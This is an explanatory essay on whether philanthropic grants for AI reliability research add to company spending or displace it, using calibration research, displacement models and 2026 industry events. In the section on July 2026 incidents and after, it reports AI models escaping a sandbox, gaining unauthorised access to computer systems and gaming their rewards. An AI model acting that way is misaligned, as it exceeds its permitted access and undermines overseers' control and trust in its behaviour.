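# Additionality and crowding out in philanthropic funding of AI reliability research

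## What additionality means for a grant to AI reliability research

Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. It matters when a charitable funder pays for work that somebody else might have paid for, such as research on the reliability of AI systems. The companies that build these systems sell them to customers who dislike wrong answers, so they have commercial reasons to do some of the same research. A foundation that funds this research may get a result nobody else would have produced, or it may fund work that a company was about to fund.

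A paper from Stanford University shows how hard it can be to tell which. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to state how likely its claims were to be true, in phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of". They started from Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta had released, and sampled many answers to the same query. A second model merged those answers into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim had appeared, and Llama learned to write such paragraphs directly. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model when a simulated reader of its text could assign accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions. The model's stated confidence matched its actual accuracy much more closely than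 that of versions trained only to be factual, and its answers were about as accurate. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and to short biographies, a task outside the training.

The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy (a philanthropic funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), the US National Science Foundation, IBM, a Stanford programme of Google Cloud credits, and a programme from the AI company Anthropic that gives researchers access to its models. They don't include amounts.

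Seventeen months later, the AI company OpenAI published research on the same fault. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces confident errors partly to tests that count only right answers, because guessing can earn points on such tests while answering "I don't know" never does. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), followed in *Nature*.

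If the Stanford group would have run the same project on government and IBM money, Coefficient Giving's grant in effect paid for whatever else the group did with the money this freed up. If a company would have found the same method by 2025, the grant brought it forward by some months. If neither is true, the grant paid for its share of a new result. The Stanford group's remedy was to retrain a model, while OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to change how they score. This difference is only weak evidence against the view that a company would have found the Stanford method anyway, because companies do not publish everything they try.

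### Reliability, robustness and calibration

Reliability work is research that makes AI systems behave as intended across the conditions they meet. Robustness and calibration both fall under it.

Robustness means behaving correctly even when inputs are unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile. A customer-service chatbot is not robust if it fails on misspelled questions or if a hostile user can talk it into ignoring its instructions. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, includes robustness under "distribution shift", a change between the conditions of training and those of use. It argues that current methods often improve behaviour on familiar inputs through surface-level shaping that fails in new or adversarial situations. The projects featured in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include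 automated stress testing of language models and a study of why attacks built against one model also work on others.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are correct, the model is overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains why this matters in practice. If two models are each right 90% of the time but only one has confidence that tracks its correctness, only that model's users get some warning of the 10% of answers that are wrong.

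The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives 100 at 95% and gets 90 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points, and because each group holds half the answers, the calibration error is their average, 12.5 points. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to do well this way on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong),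 because that score also rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score on 15 leading language models, asking each to state its confidence in words. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. This bears directly on the grant question. Commercial pressure for accuracy is easy to observe, and a funder might assume that calibration comes along with it. On this evidence it need not.

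### The counterfactual, and how money gets displaced

A grant's additionality is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025), by the economist Seema Jayachandran, compares two fundraising successes. In one, a nonprofit wins a $2 million government contract over three qualified rivals. In the other, it persuades a rich donor to give $1 million that the donor would otherwise have spent on something like a bigger yacht. The contract is twice the size, but a rival would have done similar work with it, so the donation probably adds more. Jayachandran notes that the nonprofit would have to be at least twice as effective as its next-best rival to reverse this ranking. If the nonprofit does *e* times as much good per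 dollar as the rival, the contract adds 2 × (*e* − 1) and the donation adds *e*, so the two are equal at *e* = 2.

She also concedes that nobody can observe the counterfactual and that an organisation could manipulate its estimate to impress outsiders. Both problems apply to AI research grants, perhaps more strongly, because companies usually keep the relevant plans private.

Crowding out is a fall in one party's spending on some work because another party pays for it. Crowding in is the opposite, a rise in one party's spending because another party pays. The displacement rate puts a number on this: the cents by which others cut their own spending for each dollar granted. Say a foundation grants $1 million for calibration research and AI companies respond by spending $300,000 less on it. The displacement rate is 30 cents, and total spending on calibration rises by $700,000. In general, with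 the rate *d* written as a fraction of a dollar:

rise in total spending = grant × (1 − *d*)

If the companies had instead spent $200,000 more, perhaps because the grant produced a method worth building on, *d* would be −0.2 and the total would rise by $1.2 million. The size of *d* depends mostly on how well the outside research can replace the companies' own.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money mainly to global health, uses a wedding registry in *The fungibility question* to explain how one gift can discourage or encourage another. Once great-aunt Sally has bought the toaster, another guest will not buy it, so her money has displaced theirs. But if guests have bought six of the twelve place settings, a later guest may decide to complete the set. GiveWell calls it "funging" when a donor displaces another funder's money, which that funder then uses for something else. Leverage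 means causing another party to spend money that it would have used for something else, so whatever the money would have achieved there is lost.

### Whose money is at stake

A grant for reliability work can displace spending by AI companies, governments and other philanthropists. The Stanford paper had backers of each kind. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on better-calibrated scoring of language models' reasoning, had support from the company-backed MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and one of its authors had a gift from the philanthropic donor organisation Effective Giving. Two papers are too few to show how common mixed funding is. It is also unclear what mixed funding implies, because a company named in the acknowledgements might have been willing to cover the whole cost, or it might have joined because a foundation had already paid for the staff.

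It matters which funder pulls back, because the displacement rate measures how much money leaves the work but not where it goes. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a $10 million grant for childhood vaccination replaces $10 million that a government would have spent on the same programme. The vaccinations would have happened anyway, so the grant's effect is whatever lower-priority programme the government then funds.

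In AI too, the loss from displacing another funder depends on what that funder does with the freed money, so displacing 50 cents from a foundation is quite different from displacing 50 cents from an AI company. A philanthropist with similar aims who finds a calibration project already funded will probably pay for the next reliability project on the list, and little is lost. A government science agency will fund other science, which may be valuable but have little to do with AI reliability. A company can put the freed money and staff into other safety research, into making its models more capable, or into nothing in particular. Many funders of reliability research would count more capable models as a loss, and an outsider can rarely tell which of the three happened.

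### More money, more results, or work done differently

Studies of government support for company research distinguish several kinds of additionality that are also useful for charitable grants. Input additionality is more money spent on the work, and output additionality is more results or earlier ones. *Behavioural additionality of R&D subsidies* (2009) describes a more recent third kind, behavioural additionality, which is a change in a firm's internal processes. For a research grant, this means that people do the work differently, for example by publishing work they would otherwise have kept private.

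A grant can have any of these without the others. The displacement rate measures only input. Suppose it is zero, so that a $1 million grant raises spending on calibration by the full $1 million. If the few people able to do the research are already busy, the money may just raise their pay or fund work that a company has already done in private, without adding to knowledge.

Now suppose the rate is 100 cents, so a company cuts its budget by exactly what the university receives and total spending stays the same. The grant may still have produced a result sooner, if the university group had the better idea, and so increased output without increasing spending. Or the group may reach the same result at the same time as the company would have, but release it for anyone to use. Band and colleagues did release their whole training and evaluation framework. Yet a funder cannot assume that its grant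 is the reason a result is open, because companies publish too. The OpenAI research was published openly, with a co-author at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The funder also needs to estimate what the company would have published without the grant.

In *Estimating policy mix effects*, Nana-Cheraa, Roper and Mole (2023) studied tax incentives and grants to firms. They found that tax incentives, alone or combined with grants, had input effects consistently two to three times the size of their output effects. They warn that judging a policy by input additionality alone may significantly overstate its long-term benefits. The ratio should not be applied to a university group on a foundation grant, because its situation is very different from that of a firm under a tax scheme. The warning seems safer to apply, since extra dollars are usually much easier to count than extra findings.

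Behavioural additionality is the vaguest of the three. *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* objects that the concept lacks a proper unit of analysis, meaning that studies using it do not make clear whose behaviour they mean. For an AI grant, it could be, for example, the behaviour of the grantee, who might release code, or of a company, which might start reporting its models' calibration after a university group shows how. A grant proposal that promises to "change practice" should say whose practice, because the grantee's publications are very weak evidence that any company changed what it does.

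### Average and marginal effects

Someone deciding on a grant needs to know the effect of the marginal grant, the next one a funder could make, but the available evidence tends to describe the average of all grants so far, which can be very different. Suppose a funder has made four grants of $1 million each, with displacement rates of 10, 20, 40 and 90 cents per dollar. The average rate is 40 cents, so the $4 million programme added $2.4 million of spending. But if the fifth proposal is also for $1 million and resembles the fourth grant, in an area where companies are already hiring, it will add about $100,000.

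Funders who choose well tend to take the least crowded opportunities first, which would make the marginal grant worse than the average. But later grants can also be better than early ones. A new area may have hardly anyone able to do the research at first, while a later grant can support students trained with an early one. Averages also combine unlike cases. Nana-Cheraa and colleagues found stronger input effects in low-productivity firms and stronger output effects in high-productivity firms, so a single figure would have misdescribed both groups.

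Additionality can be assessed for part of a grant as well as for the whole. On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures made a two-year grant of $1,922,145, *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, for a team led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, who co-wrote the calibration paper, to develop ways of measuring AI capabilities that factors such as writing style do not distort. It is reasonable to ask both whether the project would have happened with no grant at all and what the last $500,000 changed, and the answers could easily differ.

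### Two opposed answers

Sceptics of these grants expect companies to do reliability research anyway, because they lose customers when their models make confident errors. Supporters argue that companies improve what buyers and public rankings measure and neglect the rest, leaving gaps that only outside money fills.

OpenAI's account of its own research contains evidence for both sides. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered wrongly 26% of the time and declined 52% of the time, while accuracy fell from 24% to 22%. OpenAI thus cut confident errors sharply and accepted slightly lower accuracy to do it, as the sceptic would predict. But this is one test of two models, chosen by the company, and declining to answer is a cruder skill than stating accurate odds. OpenAI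 also says that scoreboards based only on accuracy dominate the field and push developers to build models that guess. If so, the commercial incentive partly works against reliability research.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add a point for the favourable side. They reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found no calibration figures, although OpenAI had reported on calibration for its earlier model GPT-4. They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Companies can also measure calibration without reporting it, so the finding is better evidence of a gap in reporting than in research.

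## How outside money can displace company research

According to the equilibrium argument, a stronger form of the sceptic's case, a grant can leave the total amount of reliability research unchanged even if no company had planned the project the grant funds.

Safety research benefits a company by preventing harmful failures, which means fewer lawsuits, less risk of new regulation and a better brand. Each extra dollar brings a smaller benefit, because the company tends to fix the most damaging faults first. A company that cares only about profit will therefore spend on safety until the last dollar earns as much there as it would in capability work (research that makes models more powerful). If a foundation then pays a university for safety research that the company can use, the company gets some of that research for free. Its own last safety dollar now earns less than before, so it moves money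 to capability work until the two returns match again. It ends up with as much usable safety research as it would have had without the grant, plus some spare money, which it will probably use to develop more powerful models faster.

The argument applies only to research with commercial value. Work on dangers that would appear only in far more capable systems earns companies little today, so they spend little on it and have little to cut. The argument also applies less to past grants, because until recently companies had weak commercial reasons to do research that mattered for extreme risks. Those reasons now look stronger, so donors should be wary of funding a project that a company might well do itself within a few months.

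### A small model of displacement

Call the company's own spending on some kind of reliability work *s*, and grant-funded spending on it *g*. The company can use a share *a* of the outside work in place of its own. Its benefit from all the work it can use is *B*, which rises more and more slowly, and each dollar it keeps back from this work earns *k* elsewhere. It chooses *s* to maximise

B(s + a·g) − k·s

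If the company spends anything at all, its best choice is the point where one more dollar of usable work brings in exactly *k*:

B′(s + a·g) = k

Here B′ is the benefit from the last dollar. The grant does not change *k*, so it cannot change the amount of usable work at which this equation holds. Call that amount *x*. The company's own spending is then

s = x − a·g

Each granted dollar lowers company spending by *a* dollars, so *a* is the displacement rate written as a fraction of a dollar.

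Suppose B = 20·ln(1 + x) and k = 2, with all amounts in millions of dollars. One more dollar of usable work brings in 20/(1 + x), which equals 2 when x = 9, so without a grant the company spends $9 million. If a foundation gives $3 million and the company can use all of the resulting work (a = 1), the company cuts its own spending to $6 million and total spending stays at $9 million. The company earns $6 million by using the freed $3 million elsewhere. If it can use only half of the work (a = 0.5), it spends $7.5 million and total spending rises to $10.5 million.

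In this model a grant adds only the work that the company has no use for. This is a problem for funders who judge a reliability grant by whether companies adopt the result, because a company that adopts it might otherwise have paid to produce it. The numbers are invented, and outsiders don't know *B* or *k* for any real kind of research. They can guess *a* more accurately, because people who know the field can say how close a proposal is to what company teams already do.

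Published research can also displace spending at more than one company. Suppose two companies each spend $9 million on research, keep their results secret, and can both use all of a $3 million university project. Each cuts its spending by $3 million, for a total of $6 million, so the displacement rate is 200 cents per dollar. Some of that $6 million would have paid for both companies to solve the same problem separately, so the loss of knowledge is smaller than the loss of spending. If the companies shared all their results with each other, they would cut only $3 million in total.

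### When displacement is smaller

A grant cannot displace company money if the company was spending nothing on the research. Suppose the first dollar spent on a kind of calibration research would earn a company $1.50, while capability work earns $2. The company spends nothing on the calibration research, so a $3 million grant adds the full $3 million. The absence of calibration figures from recent model cards would fit this case, but is only weak evidence for it. A very large grant can also lead a company to cut its budget to zero, after which further grant money displaces nothing. In the worked example with a = 1, the first $9 million of a $12 million grant displaces all $9 million of company money and the last $3 million adds to total spending, so the average displacement is 75 cents per grant dollar.

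Budgets also take time to change. A company that has just fixed this year's spending at $9 million will not cut it when a grant of $3 million a year begins, so the whole grant adds to total research spending in its first year. If the company then adjusts fully, the grant adds nothing in its second year, and over the two years each grant dollar displaces 50 cents of company spending. Displacement may be higher because research results last. In the second year the company may also deduct what it learned for free in the first, in which case the delay only postpones the displacement.

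A shortage of skilled people can keep a company from spending as much on research as it wants. Suppose it wants $9 million of work but can find staff for only $5 million. A $3 million grant to a university, if the company can use all the results, reduces the work it wants to $6 million, which is still more than it can staff. The company therefore keeps spending $5 million, and the grant adds $3 million to total research spending. But if the university recruits from the same small group and hires researchers the company would have hired, company research falls even when the university's results are of no use to the company.

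Outside results can also raise the return on in-house work. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm needs research of its own to recognise, understand and apply what outsiders discover. Their earlier *Innovation and Learning* (1989) used data on American manufacturers and found signs that firms do research partly to learn from others. If so, *a*, the share of outside work the company can use, is not fixed. Suppose it rises with the company's own spending, with a = 0.05·s. With the $3 million grant, the company's usable work is 1.15·s, and it does best by spending about $9.13 million, slightly more than it would with no grant, and using about 46% of the outside work. If it could have used the same 46% however little it spent itself, it would have cut its spending to about $7.6 million.

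Whether outside funding reduces or increases a company's own research can depend on how much work it takes to adopt the funded result. A company can run a finished benchmark with little expertise, but adapting a training method from a small academic model to the company's largest one takes a team that understands the method. A grant that produces such a method may give the company a reason to keep that team.

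### Neutrality and warm glow

In the 1980s, economists proved a similar result about charitable giving to public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, such as a clean lake. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) showed that moving income between voluntary contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) set out the conditions more generally, mainly that nobody loses more income than they were already giving.

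Say one resident gives $60 to clean the lake and another gives $40. The government then taxes each of them $10 and spends the $20 on the lake. If the residents cut their gifts to $50 and $30, the lake still gets $100 and each resident has as much left for other things as before. They chose that outcome before the tax and can still reach it, so they make those cuts, and the government's $20 adds nothing to the total spent on the lake.

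A foundation's grant differs from this because the money doesn't come from the company. If a stranger gives the lake $20, the two residents are better off by $20 between them. They will usually spend some of that gain on themselves and leave the rest with the lake, so the total ends up between $100 and $120. The neutrality theorem alone therefore doesn't predict that an outside grant will be fully displaced. The company model does predict this, because it assumes that *k* is constant, meaning that a company can move any amount of money into capability work without lowering the return there. That seems reasonable for a very large AI company, where a few million dollars hardly matter. At a small one, the freed money would lower the return on capability work, and the company would cut its own reliability spending by less than *a*.

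In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, James Andreoni (1990) questioned a different assumption of the theorem, that donors care only about how much the lake gets in total. He proposed that people also get satisfaction from giving, which he called warm glow. Somebody else's gift cannot provide that satisfaction, so donors cut their own gifts by less than a dollar for each dollar from elsewhere. This could explain why measured displacement among donors tends to be incomplete.

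Companies get something comparable to warm glow, because in-house research can impress recruits, customers and regulators in a way that a university's paper cannot. If a quarter of the company's benefit in the worked example comes only from its own research, the benefit becomes B = 15·ln(1 + s + g) + 5·ln(1 + s). The company still spends $9 million without a grant, but with a fully usable $3 million grant it spends about $6.9 million. The displacement rate therefore falls from 100 cents per grant dollar to about 69. Warm glow prevents only part of the displacement unless the company values its own research mainly for the impression it makes.

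### Fewer visible failures, less concern

Outside money can also displace companies' safety work by changing how much risk people perceive. When AI systems fail visibly, companies, governments and the public become more aware of the danger, and companies put more effort into safety, either by choice or because regulators make them. Failures then become rarer, awareness fades and effort falls again. On this account, a grant that prevents failures also reduces the awareness that prompts companies to act, so they put less effort into safety. This can happen even if no company would ever have done the same research.

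How far effort falls depends on how strongly companies react. Suppose each $1 million of effort prevents one visible failure, and there would be *D* failures with no effort at all. Companies spend *r* million dollars for each failure that still occurs, so s = r·(D − s − g). Solving for *s* gives

s = r·(D − g) ÷ (1 + r)

and each granted dollar displaces r/(1 + r) dollars. That is 50 cents when r = 1 and 80 cents when r = 4. Displacement is complete only if companies keep adjusting until failures return to some fixed level that they and the public will put up with.

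There is no reason to think this level is safe, because people respond to the failures they see, and a system that behaves well under observation can have hidden faults. The response can also come late and overshoot. The mechanism mostly doesn't apply to research that has no effect on visible failures, such as methods meant for much more capable systems.

One could extend this reasoning to conclude that preventing visible failures is harmful while AI systems are too weak to do irreversible damage, because a frightening but contained incident might lead to regulation or a treaty. This view requires considerable confidence that the incident will stay contained and that governments will respond sensibly, and it means accepting harm to the people affected. Smaller, earlier failures might also prompt companies to do the safety work anyway, preventing the larger incident that would have served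 as a useful warning.

Some reliability research makes failures more visible. A robustness method that stops a chatbot from failing in public may lower awareness of reliability problems, but a benchmark that exposes overconfidence in leading models should raise it. If that awareness leads companies to do more reliability research, a grant for the benchmark could crowd in company effort.

### What companies did after the incidents of July 2026

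Two disclosures in July 2026 offer a rough test. OpenAI said that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

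Both companies then slowed some work to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and a new monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built software to detect and block escape attempts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

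This fits the part of the thermostat account in which visible failures lead to more effort, but the incidents were not the only cause. OpenAI also attributed its slowdown to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Because more capable models and more alarming incidents arrived together, these events cannot show how much effect each had.

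Anthropic had also begun strengthening its security in early April, before any public incident of the July kind, because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. The company already had warnings of its own. In February it had undone three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. A company can therefore become more aware of problems well before the public sees anything go wrong.

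In the April effort, each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If outside research helps a team meet such criteria sooner, the team presumably returns to that work sooner too. If a large AI company can redirect this many people and return most of them within months, slow budgets may protect a grant's effect for less time than a funder hopes.

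In late November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. That makes a specific trigger less likely, but a general rise in concern could still have contributed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further incidents at Meta, Google and OpenAI between August and late September. Anthropic had also listed its shares on 19 November, which probably made a serious failure more damaging to the company.

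There is much less evidence that effort falls once concern about failures fades. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The reported change dates from July, the month of the Hugging Face incident, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of fading concern even if the report were right.

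OpenAI's pauses were short. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It tightened its network restrictions and monitoring in the meantime, so resuming training did not mean relaxing its precautions. It is less certain how well the fixes work. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Properly testing whether effort fades would require a long quiet period, and there was none in 2026.

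Competition limited the response throughout. In February Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic said a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the displacement model, close competition corresponds to a high *k*, which reduces a company's safety spending but doesn't change the displacement rate unless that spending falls to zero.

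None of these episodes involved an outside grant, so they cannot show whether companies cut their spending in response to one. They do suggest that the benefit of some safety work rose. If *B* in the worked example rises by half, to 30·ln(1 + x), the company wants $14 million of usable work instead of $9 million, but a fully usable $3 million grant still displaces $3 million. A grantmaker therefore cannot conclude from growing company safety budgets that displacement has stopped. Incidents may even lead companies to start funding kinds of work they did not fund before, and grants could then displace that spending too.

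The companies' work on calibration may have shrunk or grown. They moved people mostly towards security, monitoring and alignment, and Anthropic's April effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. If that pulled people off calibration, it left a gap for a grant to fill. But OpenAI says it is training its most capable models to be more honest about their capabilities and limitations, which is close to calibration.

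### Whether outside protection lets companies relax

A company might also take more risks because somebody else has made the world safer. Kaufman considered this in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding*, after a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The grant went to the division Kaufman leads at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The division looks for genetic material from pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs to catch an engineered outbreak early. SecureBio wants defences that do not depend on any single company's safeguards. But if the world can catch an outbreak sooner, an AI company might worry less about whether its models could help somebody start one.

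Kaufman judged this indirect effect real but small compared with the reputational, legal and moral pressure on companies to invest in safeguards. Early detection falls far short of preventing all the harm from an attack, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological catastrophe. He argued that if this indirect effect outweighed the direct one, it would make sense to fund work that visibly increases risk in order to motivate others, which he thought was a terrible idea. He worried more that OpenAI might point to the grant to escape pressure for costlier changes. He later told a critic that the grant was a rounding error compared with the forces acting on OpenAI, though he thought commercial pressure was currently stronger than the pressure for caution.

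This is a judgement by the recipient of the money, not a measurement. It may well be right about detection, but comparing a grant with all the pressure on a company can mislead. If the benefit in the worked example were 100 times larger, the company would want $999 million of usable work. A fully usable $3 million grant would lower the company's spending by only 0.3%, which nobody would notice, but that cut would still equal the whole grant. Kaufman's conclusion seems safer because an AI company was unlikely to build an outbreak detection network itself, and such a network replaces little of what the company's own safeguards do. Research on robustness or calibration is much closer to what companies do themselves.

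When people take less care because they are safer, economists call it risk compensation. Sam Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, though many later studies found little or no such effect. A simple model shows how the result can go either way. A company chooses how capable a system to release, *c*, and its chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − c/S, where *S* is the safety work behind the system. The company gets c + v if it avoids disaster and nothing if it doesn't, where *v* is the value of carrying on without any such system. It does best at c = (S − v)/2.

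With v = 4, doubling safety work *S* from 10 to 20 leads the company to raise *c* from 3 to 8, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 70% to 60%. With v = 0, the chance stays at 50% whatever *S* is. But if cost or technical limits keep *c* at 3, the same doubling of *S* raises the chance from 70% to 85%.

Risk compensation can occur only when a company is holding back because it fears an accident. AI companies probably held back very little until recently, which would have left little room for risk compensation. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had new safeguards. If outside research had supplied those safeguards sooner, the run might have restarted sooner, and a funder who valued the delay in itself would have to count that against the grant.

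## Comparing philanthropic and company spending

A funder worried about displacement would want to know how much AI companies already spend on reliability, but no company appears to publish that figure, or even a budget for safety research in general. Rough totals exist for philanthropic giving to AI safety and for company spending on all research, but the share of each that goes to reliability is unknown.

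### What philanthropists give

These are rough estimates, made in mid-2026, of what six large funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
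| Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1.75 billion |

Smaller funders add at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Many of the figures are guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only the grants it has published, so the true figure is probably higher. Longview's running total rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and the estimate for the year doubles that. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026, and $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety.

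Some money is also counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving, for example, has funded smaller organisations that make their own grants. Multi-year grants distort the yearly figures. In 2021 Coefficient Giving committed $11 million over five years to one research centre. Counting the whole grant in 2021 overstates spending for that year and understates it for the next four.

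The expected spending in the 2026 column depends on having enough people to choose grants. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators for technical safety research, and it said their time often limited its giving. Some of the expected money may therefore arrive late.

Most important for a reliability grant, the totals cover everything these funders call AI safety, including policy work and training for newcomers to the field. Coefficient Giving directed over $140 million to technical safety research in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. The 2025 amount is about a third of its AI safety total, and only part of it went to reliability work. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

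### What companies spend on research

According to TechSpot, OpenAI's research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025; of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that unnamed people confirmed these leaked figures to the Financial Times.

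Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimated the company's total spending for all of 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including the cost of serving customers, based on press reports of the company's projections.

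OpenAI's research in 2025 cost about 36 times what the six funders gave to AI safety. Epoch AI estimates that computing costs are growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If the six funders give as much as expected, their total will grow about 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026, so philanthropy is roughly keeping pace for now.

None of these company figures separates safety spending from other spending. Anthropic treats its computing as one resource shared by all its work and does not disclose how much goes to training, research and customers. Epoch AI divided three AI companies' spending into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Google and Meta build AI inside much larger businesses, so their accounts are even less useful.

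An investor document is also a poor guide to a company's safety effort. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal company. That is one commentator's interpretation, but a company selling shares has a reason to say little about money it spends without expecting a return, so silence in the prospectus is weak evidence that the budget is small.

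Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. Reliability research, such as a test of whether a new training method improves calibration, would be counted here, along with thousands of experiments with other aims.

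The accounting cost of such a test probably understates what the company gives up to run it. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion serving them, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving. Extra computing would presumably earn less than this average, and Anthropic's sales partners take a cut. Even so, using $1 million of computing for a calibration experiment might cost the company several million dollars in lost sales. A company is therefore more likely to skip compute-heavy reliability research, unless it expects the research to pay off commercially.

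### What counts as safety work

A 2023 estimate put the combined AI safety spending of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It covered only research on dangers from very advanced AI. The figure came from guessing the size of each company's safety team and multiplying by about twice the typical salary, to allow for offices, taxes, computing and other costs. For OpenAI, this meant 5 to 20 people at about $600,000 each. Coefficient Giving had given about $73 million to AI safety in 2022, so on this narrow count philanthropists were outspending the companies.

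The estimate is now only of historical interest, but its method shows how much the total depends on what counts as safety spending. The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026 would cost $90 million a year at $600,000 each. That is almost three times the 2023 figure for all four companies, yet hardly any of these engineers would have counted as safety researchers under the estimate's definition. OpenAI's monitoring system needs 20% more computing, which adds $200 million for every $1 billion spent on running the models it covers. This could reasonably be counted as either safety spending or a cost of running the product.

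The same problem affects universities. The 2023 estimate put their own contribution to AI safety, excluding work the philanthropists had paid for, at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, an almost 300-fold range. The low figure covers only academics in the community most concerned with extreme risks, while the high one also covers other academics.

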